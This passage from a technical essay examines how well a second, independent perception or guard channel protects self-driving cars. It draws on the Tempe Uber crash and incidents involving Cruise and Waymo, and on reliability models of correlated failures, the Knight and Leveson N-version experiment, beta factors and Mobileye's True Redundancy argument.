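The car did not warn the operator at the start of this one-second period. At the end of it, the collision was still unavoidable within the limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The car had slowed slightly by then only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

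Uber's braking limits would have left enough room to stop if the prediction had been right earlier. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Braking within those limits from its speed at that moment would have stopped it in about 42 metres.

NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for most of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. But Uber expected the system to fail at times and relied on the operator as the main safeguard, and NTSB also criticised the company for failing to manage the risk that operators would stop paying attention.

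A guard on Uber's world model could have helped, depending on which parts it used. A guard that relied on the predicted paths would have approved the plan until about 1.5 seconds before impact. One that kept its own record of positions, regardless of class, could have detected an object approaching the car's lane. It would still have had to match the "vehicle", the "bicycle" and the "other" as one object, which the main software did badly. But these detections were a fraction of a second apart and in nearly the same place, so a simple rule based on distance might have been enough.

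Even a guard that reacted only 1.2 seconds before impact could have reduced the harm if it had full control of the brakes. Police estimated that the Volvo could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop and had about 22. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than 39 miles per hour. The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of a guard missing an object because of its world model, but it does show how a system can detect an object for over five seconds without the detection affecting its plan.

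### The Volvo's own brakes

The XC90 came with a separate emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists using Volvo's own radar and camera. It was off because Uber, with Volvo's help, had built the car so that its driver-assistance features shut down whenever Uber's system was driving and came back on when a human drove.

Uber and Volvo both gave technical reasons why engineers had removed the independent channel from this car. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. The brake controller also had no rule for deciding which command to follow if the two systems disagreed. An independent channel is useful only if engineers can connect it safely.

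Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the crossing, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. It avoided her by slowing enough for her to walk clear, without necessarily stopping.

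These results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, assumed that the sensors worked ideally and had the simulated pedestrian walk in a straight line at constant speed. City Safety's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 miles per hour, about the car's speed when braking would have begun. Still, the system didn't depend on Uber's tracks or classifications, and even a much worse result than the simulated ones would have been better than the actual crash. The NTSB concluded that switching City Safety off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

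After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own system was driving. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019), but it had already studied this crash closely when it made that claim.

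### A dragged pedestrian and a utility pole

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi started to pull over, as it was designed to do after some minor collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

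The software detected her before the impact but lost track of where she was once she had fallen. A guard that checked the path to the roadside against M would have found nobody in the way, because M no longer had her in the right place. But M did record a collision, so a guard with the rule "after any contact, stay where you are" could have kept the car still without knowing where she was. The following month, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. Such a rule also creates a danger, because the car would stop in a live traffic lane after every scrape.

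A minor crash in Phoenix in May 2024 is the clearest example of an object judged harmless. An empty Waymo taxi was pulling over in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 miles per hour. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb. Waymo recalled the software of 672 vehicles the next month. It explained that its perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. The map also lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable part of the alley.

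A guard using the same world model could have prevented this crash if it had ignored the damage score and blocked the car from touching anything solid at the pole's position. But that guard would also need a way to handle plastic bags and overhanging twigs, which is why a designer wants a damage score. If the guard uses the score to avoid false alarms, it makes the same mistake as the planner and lets the car drive into the pole.

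### What crash reports cannot show

Crash reports include only the misses that ended in a crash. Nobody files a report when a car fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement, or detects one in the road late but in time to avoid a crash. Nine crashes imply about 90 misses if one miss in ten leads to a crash, and about 90,000 if one in ten thousand does. Crash reports alone can't establish which rate is closer to the truth. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death, but its crash record could not show how often the software had dropped a person's tracking history without causing a crash.

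Human supervision hides more misses from crash data, because a driver who brakes in time for a vehicle that FSD missed prevents the crash. The road-test videos that Fu and colleagues reviewed suggest that harmless errors greatly outnumber crashes. Crashes that a guard prevents are also absent from the data, so the crashes of a well-guarded car will overstate how common missed objects are compared with bad planning.

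The count of crashes is incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all the relevant crashes, and NHTSA suspects that some went unreported as a result. NHTSA (2025) had earlier opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed. Senator Markey's office (2026) alleges "dangerous gaps" in the regulator's data on automated driving in a letter that cites a Reuters investigation.

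Even when a crash is reported, what the software was doing may remain unclear. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed this and that the car's logs could settle it. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described partly redacted federal filings that report one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Finding where in the software an object was lost requires second-by-second data like the data Uber gave to NTSB.

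The reports also don't usually show whether a different channel would have detected what the first one missed. Tempe has an estimate, but it comes from 20 simulations of a single crossing with ideal sensors. A designer choosing a second channel needs to know how often it fails in situations where the first one fails, and measuring that takes many recorded misses, including those that harmed nobody.

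## What a second channel is worth when failures are correlated

Suppose a car has two channels, and each misses a pedestrian in its path once in 10,000 demands. A demand is a situation that calls on the channel to act, so this rate is its probability of failure on demand. The car brakes if either channel detects the pedestrian, so it hits her only if both miss. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint miss in 100 million demands.

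Multiplying the failure rates of two channels seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a car is safe, and Mobileye's reliability claim for its two world models rests on a calculation of this kind. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates the reduction. On its most favourable assumptions, a company would need 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's perception is good enough to make the car ten times safer than a human driver. With two independent channels, it would need 52 million.

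The chance that both channels miss a pedestrian is the chance that the first misses her multiplied by the chance that the second misses her when the first already has. The second channel's overall miss rate can be used for the latter only if the channels fail independently. Usually a miss by the first makes a miss by the second more likely, because the first probably missed her for a reason that can also affect the second, such as darkness or a parked van hiding half of her. If the first channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the second misses half of those, the joint rate is one in 20,000, and the second channel has only halved the number of misses.

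### Some scenes are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the size of this effect for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They considered all the programs that such teams might write and defined θ(x) as the proportion that would fail on input x. Later writers usually call θ(x) the difficulty of x.

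Now pick two of these programs at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the picks are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives the joint failure rate, E[θ²], where E stands for the average. A single program fails at the rate p = E[θ]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another, is by definition E[θ²] − p². It follows that

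joint failure rate = p² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product that independence would give. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that occur are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½(0.16) + ½(0.36) = 0.26, not 0.25. The coins don't affect each other and are dependent only because the same condition applies to both.

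In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood credits Hughes with a similar model for hardware, in which a component's failure probability varies with the environment. This version suits perception better, with x as a kind of scene and θ(x) as the chance that a channel misses an object in it. A trained network always produces the same output for exactly the same image, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that the uncertainty lies in which demand comes next. They also treat a demand as a whole sequence of inputs over time, which for a car means one encounter with a pedestrian rather than one camera frame. A network that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next, so successive frames are not independent tests.

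An invented example shows how much the variance matters. In 0.1 per cent of scenes, a channel misses an important object with probability 0.1. In all other scenes, it does so with probability 0.00001. Its overall rate is

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00011,

or 1.1 misses in 10,000 demands. Rare hard scenes cause about ten of every eleven misses.

If the second channel has the same rates in the same scenes, the joint rate is

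0.001 × 0.1² + 0.999 × 0.00001² ≈ 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. The product would be 1.2 in 100 million, so the true figure is more than 800 times worse. A miss by the first channel means that the scene is probably a hard one, and the second channel then misses about one time in eleven instead of one in 9,000. A third channel of the same kind would reduce joint misses only to one in a million, although the product of three rates is about 1.3 in a trillion.

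Eckhardt and Lee found the same slow progress in systems that take a majority vote. In one of their examples, each program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the designer wants the vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if their failures were independent, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others. On inputs where more than half of all possible programs would fail, adding voters makes failure more likely. For example, if each program fails with probability 0.6, a vote of three fails with probability 0.648. A car that brakes when either of two channels signals a hazard doesn't have this problem with missed objects, but it also brakes for false alarms from both.

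Safety models commonly divide driving into two kinds of scene, although real driving is less tidy. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) distinguish normal from hazardous conditions. They count a moment as hazardous if a vehicle could collide with a neighbour within five seconds, under set assumptions about braking and acceleration. They found more than 16,000 such hazards in recordings of German highways, lasting about four seconds on average. In their main calculations, they assume that the hazards perception misses are otherwise like the rest. They acknowledge that the missed hazards may be a different and harder category, which is the possibility that matters most for a second channel.

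The example also assumes that in a hard scene the two channels miss independently, each with probability 0.1. That figure is an average over hard scenes. Suppose both channels always miss in one hard scene in ten and almost never miss in the other nine. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1.1 in 10,000, but the rate at which both miss rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 10,000. The second channel is then nearly useless, and testing either channel alone would not reveal this.

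### Channels that find different scenes hard

Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes two channels that come from the same process, so that whatever is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller removed this restriction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, where each program may come from a different method of development. In the case of a car, the first channel has its own difficulty θ₁(x) and the second has θ₂(x). In a scene of kind x, both miss with probability θ₁(x)θ₂(x), and averaging over scenes gives

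joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the two channels tend to be more likely to fail in the same scenes. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, when one channel does better than its average in the scenes where the other does worse. Two channels can then do better than independent ones. Littlewood points this out for forced diversity, where the designer requires the channels to differ instead of merely keeping their development teams apart.

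If each channel in the example has its own 0.1 per cent of hard scenes, with no overlap, then when a scene is hard for one channel, the other misses with probability only 0.00001. The joint miss rate falls to about two in a billion.

| Relation between the channels | Joint misses | Reduction from the second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same world model | 1.1 in 10,000 | None |
| Both find the same scenes hard | 1 in 100,000 | 11-fold |
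| Independent | 1.2 in 100 million | About 9,000-fold |
| They find different scenes hard | 2 in a billion | About 50,000-fold |

Each channel has the same individual failure rate in every row, so a designer who knows only those rates can't tell which row applies. The favourable rows also hold only if the two channels find few of the same scenes hard. If just one in ten of the first channel's hard scenes is also hard for the second, the joint failure rate is one in a million, more than 80 times the rate under independence. To match independence, the overlap would have to be about one in 1,000, which is what chance would produce. But scenes are rarely hard by chance, because distance, darkness, dirt and unusual shapes make objects difficult for many kinds of detector.

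The formula also suggests concentrating effort on the hard scenes that the channels share. Halving both channels' miss probability in those scenes would divide the joint rate by four, whereas eliminating every miss in the easy scenes would reduce each channel's rate by about 9 per cent and leave the joint rate almost unchanged. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off: debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. A company that retrains both channels on all the incidents collected from its fleet faces the same trade-off.

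### The experiment with 27 programs

In the early 1980s, it was an open question whether separately built software fails together. Supporters of N-version programming proposed having several teams write the same program without contact, then running all the versions on a computer and taking the majority answer. Airbus already used two versions in the slat and flap control of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg. The expected gains in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

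*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program took up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

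Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with more than one failure. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain.

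Some of the shared mistakes were natural ones. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form at one of the points is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. About half of all faults involved two or more programs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

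Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence failed for this problem, and said the result might not extend to others. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. They claimed that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless.

Even so, the paper started a long argument. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the method, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students in the experiment had worked without a proper development process and with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.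 They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs. The teams in that experiment removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA team had published no failure rates and, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, had never tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on average seven times in 10,000, while the eighteen programs in an earlier experiment by Kelly had failed on 27 per cent of inputs, although Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

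The strongest evidence in the reply is a later NASA experiment. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method much closer to the one the critics favoured, and Kelly himself took part. NASA's group tested the programs on 921,000 inputs and also found that the failures were not independent. A better process may reduce shared failures, but nobody in this dispute had shown that it eliminates them.

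Joseph raised another objection that has some force for ordinary software. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed if most of its programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. But when answers differ, the system can detect a fault and respond safely, for example by turning a railway signal red. This helps little when both channels miss a pedestrian, because both report an empty lane even if the misses have quite different causes.

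The experiments also show that redundancy is useful even when failures aren't independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs failed on average four times in 100,000, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one in a million. Because redundancy still helped, Littlewood and Rushby, in *Reasoning about the Reliability*, find the usual negative reading of this evidence somewhat unfair. But they add that an average benefit doesn't help an engineer who has to assess one particular system.

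### Beta factors and dependent failure analysis

Engineers can't wait for such evidence on every system, so safety standards give them simpler methods. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, offers the beta factor. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that affect the other channel at the same time. If two similar channels each fail with probability p, the joint rate is roughly

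βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the probability that both channels fail from a shared cause, and the second is the probability that they fail together by coincidence. At p = 0.00011 and β = 1 per cent, the first is 1.1 in a million and the second about 1.2 in 100 million, so shared causes account for nearly all joint failures.

The standard's guidance gives engineers a checklist for choosing β for hardware. They score factors such as how well the design separates the channels, whether the channels use different technology, and how well the staff are trained. A better score allows a lower β, and β usually falls between 0.5 and 10 per cent. This makes sense for pressure sensors in a chemical plant, where the shared causes of failure are heat, damp and bad maintenance. The checklist has no comparable basis in experience for two networks trained on similar images.

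Gottschalk and colleagues derive almost the same formula using the correlation coefficient r, which is zero for independent failures and one for failures that always coincide. When p is small, the joint failure rate is about rp + p². Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the gain from a second channel to 100-fold, however good the two channels are. They consider correlations that low rare, and the neural networks they tested had much higher ones. In the worked example, the channels that tend to fail on the same scenes have a correlation of about 0.09, equivalent to a beta factor near the top of the range in IEC 61508.

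The correlation also depends on where the car drives, which a single number doesn't show. If the example car drives only where none of the hard scenes occur, its channels will be independent and a tester will measure a correlation of zero. On other roads, the same car with the same software has a correlation of 0.09. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that one coefficient could capture how failure varies with the input.

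ISO 26262, the automotive standard for electrical and electronic faults, uses a mainly qualitative method called dependent failure analysis. The analysis matters because the standard allows two sufficiently independent elements to share a demanding safety requirement, with each developed less rigorously than a single element would have to be. Engineers check this independence by looking for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both elements, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes the other fail. Typical causes are a shared power supply or clock, shared input data, identical components, heat or vibration that reaches both elements, and a mistake in a tool that both teams used.

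This analysis quickly exposes a guard that reads the primary world model, because the guard and the primary system share that input. It is much less likely to reveal that two separate networks are both poor at detecting people in dark clothes at dusk, because a wiring diagram shows no connection between them and neither has a fault as ISO 26262 defines it. An analyst has to think of the dark clothes first, and even then the analysis doesn't produce a failure rate.

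### A channel that may be faultless

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying the two channels' probabilities is legitimate. The assessor estimates the probability that the second channel can fail at all, instead of how often it fails. They call a channel "perfect" if it never fails on any demand, and a short program that engineers have analysed exhaustively may have a good chance of being perfect.

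Suppose the first channel fails on a demand with probability p and the second is imperfect with probability q. Both can fail on the same demand only if the first fails and the second is imperfect. Whether the second channel is imperfect doesn't depend on the demand, so for known values of p and q, the probability of both conditions is p × q. This is an upper limit on the probability of joint failure, because an imperfect channel will still handle some of the demands on which the first fails. Correlated difficulty can't raise joint failure above this limit, since the calculation already assumes that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first one does.

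If p is 1.1 in 10,000 and the second channel has a 5 per cent chance of being imperfect, the limit is 5.5 in a million. This limit is far from the product of two failure rates, but it does not depend on any assumption about which scenes are hard.

But nobody knows p and q exactly, and the assessor's doubts about them may be connected. One misunderstanding about how pedestrians behave could make both estimates too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a third number, the probability that a shared mistake undermines both estimates. If the assessor puts it at 10 in a million and conservatively assumes that both channels then fail, the limit rises to about 15.5 in a million.

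The claim of perfection has to cover the whole channel, from the sensors to the decision to brake. If a guard reads the primary world model, q is one, however good the guard's code is, and the limit is p, the failure rate without a guard. A large neural network does little better, because nobody could seriously claim that it never misses anything. Channels with a narrow task and simple sensing are better candidates, but even they must be able to sense every object that the claim covers.

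### Why testing cannot confirm independence

A company could avoid this modelling by testing its two channels together, but it would need far more demands than for testing one channel. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below p, it needs about 3/p demands without a failure. That is about 27,000 demands for one channel at 1.1 in 10,000, and about 250 million for the pair at 1.2 in 100 million.

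Multiplying the two channels' miss probabilities was supposed to spare the company the larger number of test demands. But the company may multiply them only if the channels are independent, and showing that takes just as much testing. Gottschalk and colleagues show this using the correlation between the channels' misses. The random error in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of demands, and the correlation has to be about as small as each channel's miss probability, p, before the product is roughly right. In the example, the tester again needs a few hundred million demands. Their approximation is crude for events this rare, but counting joint misses directly gives about the same number.

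A test of feasible size can still expose dependence. In a million demands, the example channels that find the same scenes hard will produce about ten joint misses. Independent channels would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of producing any, so even one joint miss is a serious warning. But if the true joint rate is one in ten million, eight times the rate for independent channels, a million demands will probably contain no joint miss. The tester can then conclude only that the joint rate is below about three in a million, which is nearly 250 times the product of the channels' individual miss rates. Knight and Leveson had an advantage here, because their 27 programs formed 351 pairs, while a car with two channels has only one.

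Testers can also look for dependence without waiting for joint misses. In 100,000 demands, each example channel misses about eleven objects, about ten of them in the same 100 hard scenes. The two channels may never have missed the same object, but a tester who sorts the results by lighting, distance or weather could see that both do badly under the same conditions. The covariance is then positive, and multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how often both channels miss the same object. Finding no such pattern doesn't show that the channels are independent, because the tester may have sorted the scenes by the wrong features.

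All these counts depend on knowing what was on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby include this among the conditions for valid statistical testing, along with test cases that match real use. Examining every disagreement between the two channels is an easy way to find objects that only one of them missed. When both miss the same pedestrian, however, they don't disagree, and the test log records a correct result. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for similarly accepting an answer as correct whenever two programs agreed on it. Counting joint misses requires a separate record of the scene, such as labels by people who didn't rely on either channel's output, or a test track where engineers placed the obstacles.

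## Separate sensors

Two channels will seldom miss the same pedestrian if they tend to fail in different scenes, and the obvious way to achieve this is to give them different sensors. A camera needs ambient light but a lidar does not, so darkness alone should not make both miss the pedestrian. Other conditions, such as heavy spray, can affect every sensor on the car at once.

### What each sensor measures

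A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction. It records finer detail than lidar or radar, and is the only one of the three that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree field of view shows a half-metre-wide pedestrian 100 metres away as about 18 pixels wide. But it doesn't measure distance, so software has to work that out from an object's apparent size, its movement between frames or the view from a second camera. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that a camera is a passive sensor, which depends on ambient light and on contrast between an object and its background. It therefore works less well in darkness, in glare, or when an object resembles its background, such as a grey coat against a grey wall.

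A lidar emits laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 0.2 microseconds comes from something 30 metres away. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports millimetre precision for the company's lidar. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works at night as well as during the day. It works poorly on surfaces that return little light, such as black cloth or glass that deflects the pulse. It can also miss thin objects that fall between its beams, like the chains that Waymo's cars hit.

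Radar does the same with radio waves. Car radars mostly operate at about 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres. That is hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog and dust almost undisturbed. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect), which lets the radar measure speed directly.

Radar measures direction poorly. Its beam width, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 10-centimetre antenna has a beam about 2.2 degrees wide. At 100 metres, that beam is nearly 4 metres across, wider than a traffic lane. Such a radar can't easily distinguish a stopped car from a sign beside the road. Many older driver-assistance systems ignored stationary echoes for this reason, so they risked missing a broken-down van. Newer imaging radars combine many antennas to get narrower beams.

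### Conditions that affect several sensors

The physics suggests roughly the following pattern, although the details depend on the product and on how bad the conditions are.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Badly affected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Low sun | Badly affected | Slightly affected | Unaffected |
| Fog or dust | Badly affected | Affected | Hardly affected |
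| Heavy rain or spray | Badly affected | Badly affected | Affected |
| Mud or snow on the sensor | Blocked | Blocked | Weakened |
| Small object | Affected | Affected | Badly affected |
| Object behind a van | Blocked | Blocked | Usually blocked |

Only darkness and low sun are mainly camera problems. Fog also affects lidar, because lidar uses light too. If visibility is 100 metres, meaning that contrast falls to 5 per cent at that distance, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast. A laser pulse has to cross those 50 metres twice, so only about 5 per cent of the usual echo returns. Lidar can still do better than a camera, because light scattered back by nearby droplets arrives before the echo from the object, and the receiver can separate the two. A camera adds up all the light that arrives and records a white haze.

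This may explain an example that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave in a talk in August 2026. Pplware's *Waymo revela o erro que está a impedir a Tesla*, a Portuguese report of the talk, describes a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera recorded almost nothing while the lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. In thick enough dust, the lidar will also fail to detect the pedestrian. Radar may then be the only sensor still receiving an echo, and a person reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car does.

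Spray from a lorry is worse than fog of the same depth because it also wets the sensor covers. Mud and slush can block a camera and a lidar mounted side by side within the same second. Dolgov warned that a leaf on a sensor can immobilise an autonomous car, and described a Waymo vehicle whose wipers could not remove a branch stuck to it. The branch covered only some of the car's sensors, so it was able to drive back to its depot using the rest.

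Using different types of sensors doesn't help detect a pedestrian behind a parked van. Sensors on the same roof have nearly the same line of sight, and neither light nor automotive radar waves pass through sheet metal. Radar occasionally detects a hidden vehicle from waves that bounce off the road beneath the vehicle in front, but designers can't rely on this.

Channels with different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to sensing. Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input, useful when visibility is poor. If two channels use the same map and it shows a clear road where there is now a wall, both can miss the wall. A shared clock, a shared computer, or a shared list of the kinds of object that count as obstacles can also cause both channels to fail.

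### Complementary and redundant sensors

Most self-driving cars use complementary sensors, which each supply part of the information that software fuses into one world model. Waymo says lidar provides the geometry, cameras provide the meaning of signs and signals, and radar provides the speeds. With redundant sensors, each of two sets can support a complete world model, so the car could drive with either set alone.

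Weast, writing in 2020 for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, argues that complementary sensors overlap but are not independent. If mud covers the front camera or a metal plate in the road confuses the radar, a system designed to rely on all its sensors may be unable to interpret the scene.

This criticism applies less to Waymo's design than to the general type. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* reports from Dolgov's talk that each sensor has its own processing system before the results are fused. The car with the branch also shows that Waymo's software can cope with losing a sensor, at least long enough to get home. But the fusion software is still a shared cause of failure. In Tempe, both radar and lidar detected Elaine Herzberg, but the software that combined their detections repeatedly discarded the history that would have shown where she was going.

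Fusing sensors still has an advantage, because it combines weak evidence. Suppose a car starts with a 10 per cent probability that a pedestrian is ahead, and the camera records a faint image that is six times more likely if a pedestrian is there than if the road is empty. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, or 40 per cent. A faint lidar echo alone would have the same effect. If each channel reports a pedestrian only above 50 per cent, neither reports one. A fused system multiplies the odds by six twice, provided that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and reaches 36:9, or 80 per cent. Keeping the sensors separate protects the car from errors in fusion but can miss a pedestrian for whom each sensor has only weak evidence.

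Waymo also describes a guard, which it calls an "independent onboard validation layer". This separate AI-based system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can stop a dangerous one. Waymo doesn't disclose whether the layer builds its own world model from the sensors. If it uses the fused model instead, it can catch bad plans but not missed objects.

### Mobileye's two channels

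Mobileye, which developed the RSS rules, calls its redundant approach True Redundancy. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, each of which must detect everything around the car. Each channel builds its own world model, and the system applies the RSS rules to each model separately. The finished car relies mainly on the camera channel and uses the radar-lidar channel as a backup.

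Separate sensors are the developer's own answer to the criticism that RSS relies on the primary system's world model. If the camera channel misses a pedestrian at dusk but the radar-lidar model contains her, the second RSS check, which uses that model, calls for braking. The car still needs a rule for handling disagreements between the channels, and that rule must not let the camera channel override the warning.

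The separation is incomplete. Neither radar nor lidar can detect the colour of a traffic light, so the radar-lidar channel must get it from another source, such as a camera or a radio signal from the junction. Redundancy is therefore easier to achieve for physical obstacles than for signals. Both channels also use RSS. If its settings assume that no vehicle ahead can brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, and one does, both checks will allow too small a gap. Mobileye's driving system also relies on maps built from data collected by ordinary cars, and if both channels use the same map, they share its errors.

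### How much independence the argument needs

The reasoning behind the design comes from the original RSS paper, in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one accident that is the car's fault in a billion hours. Test driving can't demonstrate a rate that low.

They propose three subsystems instead, each engineered separately and based on a different technology. Each judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car treats it as safe if at least two of them judge it safe. A safety-critical miss occurs when the sensing system mistakes a dangerous situation for a harmless one, and a safety-critical ghost is the reverse, which may make the car brake hard at speed with another car close behind. With this vote, the car makes either mistake only if at least two subsystems make it together.

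Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume that the subsystems are fully independent. They define two events A and B as "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B).

If c is 1, the events coincide no more often than independent events would, and if c is 10, they may coincide up to ten times as often. The condition is one-sided because two subsystems failing together less often than chance predicts is not a safety problem.

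Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p in an hour, and every pair satisfies the condition. The three subsystems form three pairs, so the probability that at least two miss is at most 3cp². With c equal to 1, a limit of one in a billion per hour requires each subsystem to miss at most about once in 55,000 hours. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 164,000 hours of testing without a miss, which a large test fleet can manage.

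The allowed miss rate and the length of the test then depend on c. The definition of c assumes nothing about the channels, because some value of c satisfies it for any pair. If the two always fail together, c = 1/p and the second channel adds no protection. For the earlier pair of channels, for which the same scenes were hard, c was about 830. At that value, each subsystem would be allowed only about one miss in 1.6 million hours, and the test would take nearly 5 million hours.

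The value of c is also not a fixed property of the design. Suppose all three subsystems always miss one kind of object, such as a low steel beam in heavy spray, and the car meets it once in 10 million hours. The fused system then fails at least that often, which is a hundred times as often as the target allows. Improving the subsystems in other situations lowers p but does not remove these joint misses, so c rises. A tester who runs each subsystem for 164,000 hours has less than a 2 per cent chance of meeting such a beam, so the separate tests would probably succeed and lead to a wrong conclusion.

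Mobileye's present design has two channels, so it can't take a majority vote. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, the probability of a miss is at most cp², but the car also brakes for ghosts from either channel. The original argument covered both misses and ghosts, but only the part about misses applies here.

Weast applies the argument to two channels and omits c. He wants at least 10 million hours between sensing failures that would prevent the car from following RSS. For a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel that each fail once in 10,000 hours, he multiplies the two figures to get 100 million hours. He estimates that 100 test cars could demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure for one channel in a few months. Weast says the result is 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but he also estimates that people have an injury accident about every 50,000 hours, which would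 make it 2,000 times safer.

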